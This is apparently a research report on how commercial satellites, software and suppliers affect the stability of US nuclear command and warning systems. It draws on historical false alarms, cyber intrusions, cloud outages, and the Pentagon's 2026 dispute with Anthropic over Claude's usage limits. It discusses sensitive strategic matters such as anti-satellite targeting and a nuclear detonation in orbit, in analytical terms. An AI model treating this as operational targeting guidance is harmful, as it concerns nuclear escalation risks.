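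The value of 60 for A may be far too low, because striking first against an enemy that can retaliate might be almost as ruinous as being struck first. The Russian contribution to the Carnegie volume *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) refers to calculations indicating that neither Russia nor the United States could reduce the damage from retaliation to an acceptable level by attacking first. If A were 190 and B 200, the threshold would be 0.95, and even the loss of a nuclear-only satellite would not justify a strike.

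This is a good reason to think that losing one satellite would not lead directly to an all-out attack, provided leaders believe the calculations. It is less reassuring about smaller steps, such as bombing an anti-satellite site or moving missiles out of their garrisons. These would do far less damage, so a frightened government might take them on much weaker evidence. Acton and his co-authors warn that the United States could mistake the dispersal of Chinese missiles for preparation to use them, which would raise its own estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

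The example also leaves out officials' ability to check for an attack. If a satellite fails, radars can still show whether missiles are in flight, and officials can telephone the other capital. But radars can't show whether the enemy plans to launch in an hour, which is what officials would wonder after losing a satellite.

### What private ownership changes

Schelling, Posen and Acton wrote mainly about governments and their armed forces. A commercial network also involves civilian customers and a company with its own interests.

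Civilian use gives more people a reason to disrupt the network and adds ways for it to fail by accident. Criminals may hack it for money, an enemy may jam it to hamper ordinary military traffic, or it may simply break down. Suppose that the probability of a disruption in a crisis that stays conventional is 0.5 for a commercial network, against 0.2 for the shared military satellite. The state would then see disruptions in 530 of 1,000 crises, and each would raise its estimate of the probability of a nuclear attack only from 0.1 to 0.15, too little to cross any of the thresholds in the table. However, officers who are used to outages may dismiss one caused by a real attack, and an enemy preparing such an attack could take advantage of this.

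An attack on a shared system could also cut off banks, ships and emergency services, which would put a government under public pressure to respond, whatever the attacker intended. Customers in other countries would suffer too, which could draw in governments that had stayed out of the war.

A company may also act for reasons unrelated to the crisis. It might restrict its service over a war zone to protect its staff or reputation, or release a faulty software update at a critical moment. The military might not know at first whether an attack, a fault or a business decision had caused the disruption. Similarly, the enemy could not be sure whether a company that moved satellites or extended its coverage was following orders from Washington.

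Schelling's most reassuring result comes from his first model, in which small chances of an irrational attack stay small because both sides know exactly what those chances are. Privately run systems weaken this result because neither government can know how a company will behave under pressure, and the company may not know either.

Commercial repair craft are a less familiar source of confusion. Hays and Mineiro point out that almost any satellite that can maneuver could approach another and damage it, and that the technology for refueling satellites or removing debris closely resembles anti-satellite weapon technology. In 2022 China's Shijian-21 towed a dead satellite out of the high orbit where the most important US nuclear command satellites operate. If a company's repair craft drifted toward a warning satellite during a war, the company's assurances might do little to convince the satellite's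 operators that the craft was harmless.

Finally, it may be unclear whose system the enemy hit. An attacker might not know that a commercial satellite carried nuclear-related messages, and the company might not know either if the military had only leased capacity. Allies might disagree about how serious the attack was. NATO says that an attack in space could trigger its mutual-defense commitment, but that it would decide case by case.

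Shabbir (2026), a researcher in Islamabad, argues in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk* that this ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely, and notes that private systems such as Starlink have already become targets in the war in Ukraine. Shabbir proposes that governments formally classify any commercial satellite they use for nuclear command as strategic infrastructure, and agree to notify one another of incidents in space.

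Notification has few obvious drawbacks, while classification is a harder choice. Classification would discourage an enemy from attacking a satellite it might otherwise hit without knowing its purpose, but it would also reveal which satellites to target in a nuclear war. The loss of a classified satellite would be more alarming, because the owner could no longer assume that the attacker hadn't known what it was for.

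### Hundreds of satellites instead of a few

The main argument for shared and commercial networks is that they are hard to destroy. Hays and Mineiro quote General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, who asked "how many satellites do I have to shoot down" to disable nuclear command if it were spread across 400 satellites.

In the example, such a network seems to offer a real benefit, mainly by keeping the harm from being struck first (B) low. Losing one of four satellites might raise B from 100 to 150 or 200, while losing one of 400 would hardly change it. The threshold would stay near 0.6, and leaders would have time to find out what had happened. An enemy that wanted to blind or silence the United States would have to attack on a scale that was hard to mistake for anything else.

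It depends, however, on the satellites failing one at a time. A software fault, an intrusion into the control center or a nuclear weapon could disable many of them together. Hays and Mineiro describe a "most disturbing" scenario in which Russia or China, having seen how much commercial satellites helped Ukraine, decides that the best use for a single nuclear weapon is to explode it in low orbit. The explosion could raise peak radiation in parts of the Van Allen belts, the zones of charged particles around the Earth, by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Hays and Mineiro put the direct financial damage at close to $500 billion and the wider economic cost at over $3 trillion. But the explosion would kill nobody directly and would be outside any country's territory, so an attacker might hope to avoid nuclear retaliation.

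A network that can survive any conventional attack may give an enemy a reason to use a nuclear weapon in space. Having many satellites is still an advantage, because most enemies in most crises would hesitate to be the first to use a nuclear weapon since 1945. But unless the satellites are hardened, a large network gives more protection in a conventional war than in one that has turned nuclear. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on stationing nuclear weapons in space.

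The Pentagon is separating much of its conventional satellite communications traffic from its nuclear traffic. Separation gives an enemy less reason to attack the nuclear satellites, but it also makes the loss of one look much more like the start of a nuclear war. According to an analysis by Robert Wilson and Russell Rumbaugh, the separation has strategic consequences but "may not have been a strategic decision", which Hays and Mineiro call troubling.

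### Does sharing deter attack?

Some analysts think sharing can make an attack less likely. In the 2021 Atlantic Council paper *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa suggest there may be "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders leave a target alone because it might be nuclear. They also note that states have struck dual-capable systems in past wars without causing a nuclear war.

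This argument concerns weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, such as bombers and missiles, and it applies only partly to command systems. A bomber matters to an enemy mostly for the bombs it carries, but a communications satellite may support an entire conventional campaign, so an attacker would gain more by destroying it. The attacker can also jam or hack the satellite without destroying it, and may think this is less risky.

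Successful deterrence would also make each remaining attack on the satellite more dangerous. Suppose sharing deterred enemies enough to cut the probability of an attack on the satellite in a conventional war from 0.2 to 0.05. The state would then lose its satellite in 125 of 1,000 crises instead of 260. But 80 of those losses would still precede a nuclear attack, so any loss would raise the state's belief that one was coming to 0.64, above even the highest threshold in the table.

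### Views from Russia and China

Whether sharing deters anyone depends on how Russian and Chinese leaders see it. The 2017 volume by Acton and colleagues is useful because Russian and Chinese specialists wrote its main chapters after interviewing officials and officers in their own countries. But they wrote as independent scholars for an American institute and did not speak for their governments.

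The Russian authors Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov think an unintended nuclear war is a serious danger and that most of their colleagues underestimate it. Russian strategists tend to assume that escalation would be a deliberate, rational choice. They also believe that NATO's precision weapons depend on satellites, a weakness that Russia "could not fail to take advantage of" even in a non-nuclear war. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think communications satellites, some of which also serve nuclear forces, could be targets. They think early-warning satellites would probably be left alone, but they aren't certain. Like Acton, they think the loss of Russia's own warning satellites could lead Moscow to prepare its missiles for launch.

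Tong Zhao and Li Bin, the Chinese authors, also consider the risk real, but less serious than many foreign experts believe. Most Chinese experts fully trust their country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspect that American warnings about escalation are meant to obstruct China's military modernization. Some have argued that in a conventional war China should consider destroying American early-warning satellites so that its missiles could reach regional targets. Supporters of anti-satellite attacks tend to see the resulting confusion as a tactical advantage. Zhao and Li point out that the same confusion could lead the United States to mistake an exercise for nuclear attack preparations.

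Chinese and Russian strategists have discussed attacking satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional roles, which is evidence against the idea that sharing reliably protects American satellites. China's treatment of its own forces gives the idea more support. According to Zhao and Li, protecting conventional forces was not China's reason for mixing them with nuclear ones, but China has since found that the mixture may discourage American attacks and is reluctant to separate them. The authors attribute Russia's mixing to cost and administrative convenience.

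The volume appeared before companies had launched the large low-orbit networks that armed forces now use. Later statements suggest that private ownership would not protect a satellite from attack. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" space systems could be legitimate targets for retaliation. That year, Chinese military researchers led by Ren Yuanzhen called for ways to disable Starlink satellites if they threatened China's security. Both statements were reactions to the use of commercial satellites in conventional war, and neither shows how Moscow or Beijing would treat one that it believed was part of NC3.

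Hays and Mineiro write that, after decades of Cold War experience, Washington and Moscow broadly agree that interfering with nuclear command systems is destabilizing and could be a step toward nuclear war. They find that Washington has no such understanding with Beijing, whose leaders may even see some value in the uncertainty. China has also begun to deploy warning satellites and may be moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack. If it does, an American strike on those satellites in a conventional war could make Chinese leaders fear that they must use their missiles or lose them.

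## Case reports: failures and intrusions in commercial components

In November 1961, during the standoff over Berlin, a telephone line failure cut off the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, from its early-warning radars. SAC officers had minutes to decide whether the lines had failed or Soviet missiles had hit the radars. Investigators, auditors and reporters have documented several failures of this kind inside nuclear warning and control. More recent failures and intrusions have affected commercial software and services that the government shares with many other customers. None of these recent incidents is known to have disabled any part of NC3.

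### The 1961 line failure

Fryklund (1962) described the incident about four months later in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star. At 5 a.m. in Omaha, lights on a board at SAC headquarters signaled trouble with the two radar stations meant to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. Officers called Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. An enemy might well have begun an attack by destroying the radars, so General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, did not wait for an explanation before ordering the alert bombers, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to their runways.

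Contact returned after just over four minutes, and SAC learned that the radars were unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Half the bomber force was ready to take off 12½ minutes after Power's order.

Each radar station had two main routes for its data, so the failure should have been almost impossible. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, one route from Greenland used an undersea cable and a commercial microwave network. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere and finished on commercial circuits. Companies leased out lines and also supplied staff, with RCA employees running the Greenland station until January 1962.

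All these routes ended at Colorado Springs. Fryklund reported that the backup lines "all ran together at one point", where the trouble occurred, and that the military had since separated them.

The Pentagon withheld the exact cause, and later accounts conflict. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* attributes the failure to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Disaster-Wise's blog post *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) attributes it to a telephone technician. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to an AT&T switch, but it also counts three radar stations, and the third did not open until 1963. AT&T's involvement is plausible because the company ran most American long-distance lines. The shared point of failure is much better documented than the company involved or what went wrong there.

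The accounts also differ on what ended the alarm. Fryklund says it ended when the lines came back. The Canadian Pugwash Group says SAC had meanwhile reached a B-52 flying near Greenland, whose crew radioed the radar station and confirmed that no attack had taken place. SAC also had no intelligence of Soviet preparations, so an attack seemed unlikely from the start.

### The 1979 test data

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass missile attack. NORAD had been testing a new warning computer system, the 427M, and simulated data from the test software somehow entered the live display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

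More than 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be on their way, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. The Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would include the president. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

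SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors in addition to NORAD's processed version. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and reporting no missiles. According to Brown, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data went out for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment.

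Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that account a distortion. NORAD's investigators spent about four months on the problem and could not reproduce it. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

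NORAD then moved testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. In March 1980, while that site was unfinished, a smaller version of the same mistake occurred. During tests of a new radar not yet in service, the system matched a simulated target to a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). NORAD convened a conference about a minute later.

The November alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, wording that Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, considered gratuitously insulting. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and go on alert themselves. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as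 good as American ones. Schelling had described this kind of reciprocal fear, which in this case would have started with a computer fault.

### The 1980 chip failure

A hardware fault caused three more false alarms between May 28 and June 6, 1980. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a declassified Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timings. During the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

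The second began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3. SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's screens stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

According to Senators Hart and Goldwater's report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the command posts were by then convinced that the data was wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically set off precautions, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

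On June 6 NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the fault recurred. Software that NORAD had added to catch it did not work. SAC's crews started their engines a second time, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

The fault was in a device that packaged NORAD's results for the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent those posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 74175 chip, a standard commercial part that cost 46 cents, began changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff saw no missiles, and they had no display of the outgoing messages.

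Officers elsewhere recognized the error because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. False data showing the same plausible attack at every command post would have been harder to recognize, because it would have failed only the first of these tests.

Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, then 2,200, and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but it probably came during the June 3, 1980, alarm, which better fits the hour and the jump in numbers.

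It is unclear how far the commercial equipment was to blame. Engineers concluded that the chip had caused the alarms, but NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Any chip can fail, and the more serious faults were in the design around it. The messages sent to check the line looked like attack warnings, and the system did not compare outgoing messages with the data behind them. NORAD changed the message format, added the missing comparison and installed a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

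For the 427M, NORAD had to use the same commercial Honeywell computers as other commands, although they were not designed to process data as it arrived. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that NORAD had postponed 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. Making the standard software work fast enough cost nearly $3 million a year. In September 1979, two months before the first big false alarm, the Air Force had accepted a system that GAO called "deficient".

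GAO traced the program's delays to the choice of computers and to divided management, but it traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks. Hart and Goldwater had put more blame on purchasing rules, complaining that NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers. GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the alarms.

### The 2010 loss of contact

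On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the fleet. The break lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010).

Buried cables connect a squadron's missiles to five launch control centers, which take turns communicating with them. One center began transmitting in the wrong time slot and jammed the others. Contact returned after crews isolated that center and shut it down, the head of Global Strike Command said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*. Security forces then spent several hours checking all 50 launch sites in person.

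Investigators found that a replacement circuit card was an eighth of an inch from being fully seated in its slot, according to the Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. The same fault had occurred in 1998, after which investigators recommended laying a straightedge across the cards to check that they were level. The Air Force never adopted some of their recommendations.

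The Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles, because an airborne crew could have taken over (Associated Press, 2010). John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, still called the failure "a big deal". He said at a panel covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 300 shifts he had seen a single missile lose contact "maybe three or four times". Both views are reasonable, because the airborne backup used a separate path, but the four ground control centers that should have backed up the faulty fifth were useless until crews found it.

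### How much the human checks prove

People caught every known false alarm before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. Five years later, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The judgments differ partly because the senators were considering a nuclear launch, which was still many steps away, while GAO was considering the reactions of the forces, some of which had started their engines.

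Officers also had frequent practice with the checks. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, about two a week, and 3,703 routine ones. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. Such practice makes officers good at spotting familiar errors, but it can also make them too relaxed. Shulman was disturbed by what he saw as "complacency" about false alerts, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real warning.

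The known cases are a selected sample. SAC kept the 1961 failure secret for four months, partly because it feared that the public would think the country had nearly gone to war by mistake. The public did not learn of the alarm of May 28, 1980, for decades. NORAD officials estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of these errors before June 1980. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its 1985 testimony, reports that false events were still occurring after the repairs.

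This selection hides how often the checks came close to failing, though not the worst outcome, since everyone would know if a false alarm had started a nuclear war. It may also hide faults that would suppress a real warning, because no real attack has ever tested the system. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar false data, but the record contains no answer.

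Most of the documented alarms also occurred outside superpower crises. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. The 1961 failure did happen during a crisis, and SAC reacted more strongly than in 1980, sending its bombers as far as the runways.

### Common-cause failure

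In both 1961 and 2010, a single fault disabled several paths that were meant to back each other up. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

Suppose two warning channels each give a false indication of attack once in 1,000 cases. If they are independent, both will be wrong once in 1,000 × 1,000 cases, or once in a million. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's errors come from a component they share, such as a chip, a power supply or a piece of software. The shared component causes false indications in both channels in 1 percent of 1 in 1,000 cases, which is 10 in a million. The remaining errors coincide by chance about once in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million.

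| Arrangement | Joint errors per million cases |
|---|---|
| Two channels, nothing shared | 1 |
| Two channels, 1% of errors shared | 11 |
| Three channels, 1% of errors shared by all three | 10 |
| Two channels, 0.1% of errors shared | 2 |

Adding a third channel that contains the same component barely helps, and making the first two channels more different helps far more. At 100 ambiguous detections a year, roughly the rate in 1979 and 1980, a joint error rate of one in a million would produce an error about once every 10,000 years, and a rate of 11 in a million would produce one about every 900 years.

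An outside event can also cause several systems to fail together, even if they share no purchased part. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted all three early-warning radar stations then operating. The stations were thousands of miles apart, but the storm affected them all because they all used radar. SAC at first suspected Soviet jamming. Delores Knipp, a space physicist who studied the incident, told CBS News that NORAD's space weather officers were still trying to explain the storm to their superiors while SAC was preparing more aircraft for launch.

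After June 1980, NORAD applied the lesson by switching to a backup computer that, as the Department of Defense memo stressed, used "completely different hardware and software". Such variety is harder to preserve with commercial technology because competing suppliers often buy the same chips, run the same operating system or rent space in the same cloud, and any of them can unintentionally introduce a new shared part.

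### Intrusions through suppliers

Random faults seldom produce errors that look like a convincing attack, but an intruder can choose what to change and try to hide it. Hays argues that replacing analog equipment with digital in NC3 creates weaknesses in networks and supply chains, some of which the old systems did not have. The best-documented intrusions near the nuclear enterprise reached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that designs and maintains nuclear warheads. NNSA does not run the warning system or carry launch orders, so neither of the two intrusions described below breached NC3.

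In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates for Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed the altered updates. The intruders went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Department of Energy. The department said the code had reached only business networks and had not affected its essential national security work, including the NNSA's. The first altered updates went out in March, but nobody warned of the compromise until December, when the security company FireEye traced a theft of its own tools back to Orion.

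Those customers had followed security specialists' advice to install updates promptly from the genuine supplier. Even an isolated computer needs updates, and an altered update could corrupt data or stop the machine without further instructions from outside.

In July 2025 intruders exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft linked the attacks to groups based in China. A patch it had issued earlier that month did not fully fix the flaws. The Department of Energy confirmed that the NNSA was among the victims but said that only a very small number of systems were affected. It credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaws. In this case the cloud version was safer because Microsoft maintained it, while customers had to protect their own servers.

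The cloud has a different weakness because the supplier's staff may need access to it. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers could not enter the systems directly. They gave instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who typed in the commands. Some escorts lacked the technical knowledge to recognize a harmful command. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. ProPublica did not report any theft or sabotage through the arrangement.

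The escorts illustrate a risk with human checks in general. In 1980 the officers at SAC had independent sensor data and knew what an attack should look like. An escort with neither the data nor the training could approve each step without actually checking it.

The closest wartime example is the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company whose network the Ukrainian armed forces used. As Russia invaded in February 2022, intruders reached the network's management system and disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but the satellite was undamaged. Operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The United States and its allies later attributed the attack to Russia. The attack's effects crossed borders, as theory predicts for a shared network, but did not draw new countries into the war.

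Much of the evidence on intrusions comes from statements that the victims made within days, before they had finished investigating, and both agencies and suppliers have reasons to play down the damage. The statements about the NNSA may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than the declassified records of 1979 and 1980, which include internal timings and test results.

### Outages in shared services

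Companies have also disabled their own services by accident. The suppliers' accounts of five recent failures describe ordinary mistakes that spread because many computers depended on the same software or settings.

| Failure | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | Withdrawn after 78 minutes; some repairs took days |
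| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a settings update crashed the software that approves requests | About three hours for most services |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Software running the core of the network failed | About two and a half hours |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Two automatic processes clashed and erased an address that other services needed | About 15 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | A faulty settings change disrupted the system that directs users' traffic | About eight hours |

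The failure came from CrowdStrike software that customers had installed to protect their computers from intruders. Withdrawing the update did not restore computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Backup computers from several manufacturers would not have protected a military command post if they had all run this software and accepted the update at the same time.

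Amazon's case shows that backups can contribute to a failure. The company ran several copies of the process that updated its internal address records, so that one could continue if another stopped. Two copies were doing their normal jobs when one, which had fallen behind, applied an old set of records just as the other was deleting that set as out of date.

The outage affected Starlink users around the world, although the network's thousands of satellites were still in orbit and undamaged. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service had failed along the entire front. The argument that hundreds of satellites are harder to disable than a few holds for missiles aimed at satellites one by one, but it does not cover the software that all the satellites use.

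None of these outages is known to have interrupted a missile warning or a launch order, and systems built for nuclear war have separate links that should have continued to work. The effect on routine military work close to NC3 is harder to judge, because the Pentagon rarely publishes which offices lost which services. A three-hour outage would be a nuisance on most days, but in the hours before a possible war it could cut officers off from the shared documents, messages and intelligence they use to decide whether an alarm is credible. It would also look, for a while, like the start of an attack. Deliberate cutoffs by a supplier are a separate problem, because engineers cannot repair them.

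### What auditors have tested

Public audits of current cybersecurity cover weapons in general, nuclear warhead work and missile defense more than NC3 itself. GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. Some program officials dismissed such results as unrealistic.

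The testers' experience with operators is especially relevant to a warning center. In one test, the operators did not suspect an intrusion because unexplained crashes were normal for their system. In another, the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Brown had feared this habit in 1980. GAO did not name the systems, so nobody outside the government can tell whether any of them belonged to NC3.

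Also in 2018, the Pentagon's inspector general found that some facilities holding missile defense data had not fixed known software flaws, including one dating from 1990. In 2022 GAO found that the NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, and that contractors oversaw their suppliers inconsistently. These audits examined whether offices followed good practice and did not simulate an attack during a nuclear crisis.

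A fiscal year 2018 law requires the heads of STRATCOM and U.S. Cyber Command to assess together, every year, how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. The assessments are classified, so outsiders do not know what the testers attempted, whether they examined the commercial services around NC3 as well as the certified equipment inside it, or how many of the weaknesses they found remain.

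## Case reports: disputes between the Pentagon and its suppliers

A company can also limit or withdraw its technology, and the government can force a company out. The fullest public record of such a dispute concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, because emails, internal memos and officials' declarations came out in its lawsuits against the Pentagon. The record on SpaceX is thinner, but it includes decisions to limit a service during a war. Neither record shows that the company's technology is part of the systems that deliver nuclear warnings or launch orders.

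### The missile-attack question

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

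During the talks, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if Claude could stop a missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, dates the exchange to early December and describes the missiles as hypersonic. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

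*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a January meeting and a hypothetical attack with one intercontinental ballistic missile. An unnamed defense official characterized Amodei's reply as an offer to take a call and "work it out".

Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". Its spokesman told Semafor that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defense, and people familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception for that purpose.

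Michael wrote in a court declaration in March 2026 that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of their limits. The signed declaration supports Semafor's date, but Michael was a party to the argument and wrote it after Anthropic had sued. Both sides could be partly right if Amodei offered a standing exception for missile defense and suggested a call for uses that nobody had foreseen.

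A rule requiring such a call would be unworkable because an interceptor crew would have only minutes to act, with no time to find an executive. Michael was asking who would have the final say, and the scenario did not describe an existing dependence on Claude. The Missile Defense Agency uses C2BMC to coordinate missile defenses, and no public record shows Claude being used for that purpose.

### Law, reliability and the ultimatum

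The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military AI. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it would not accept a contract that ruled them out.

Amodei accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. A developer has knowledge about its model's reliability that a customer may lack, but it has no special authority to decide what surveillance the law should allow.

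The US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026 added to the distrust. Afterwards, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, through which the military used Claude, about the model's role. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael later wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic denied expressing concern. The court found no sign that the company had tried to stop this use of Claude, and both sides agreed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

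On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Judge Rita Lin pointed out in the district court's order that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

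Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

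### The removal memos

In a memo, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Press reports date the memo to March 6, though Lin dates it to March 5. It covered all Pentagon systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Davies told officials to prioritize systems supporting critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, Alper (2026) reported for Reuters in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*.

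Only Davies could grant an exemption. To get one, an office had to show that the use was mission-critical, that it directly supported national security operations and that "no viable alternative exists". It also had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the 180-day deadline that they had complied.

The order of priority does not prove that Claude was running in NC3. Davies was writing about every Pentagon system, and an official who ranked them by the harm a failure could do would put nuclear weapons first even without knowing whether any nuclear office used Claude. A system "supporting" nuclear weapons could also be a parts database or a planning tool.

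The Pentagon probably lacked a full inventory of where its contractors used Anthropic's products. On July 9, four months after the first memo, the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking contractors to find out, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

The exemptions suggest that officials expected some offices to find Claude hard to replace. CBS News reported that the military was using it in the war with Iran, mainly to sift and summarize intelligence reports. Such work could reach a nuclear commander indirectly. The memo supports only the "inferred" grade for NC3 itself.

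Anthropic had one documented link to the nuclear weapons enterprise. It had worked with the NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, on a tool to detect people using AI to seek nuclear weapons knowledge for harmful ends, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The tool had no part in nuclear command or warning. The agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic after Trump's announcement.

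Code that a contractor has already written with Claude could also remain in use after the model is removed. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon could forbid this separately.

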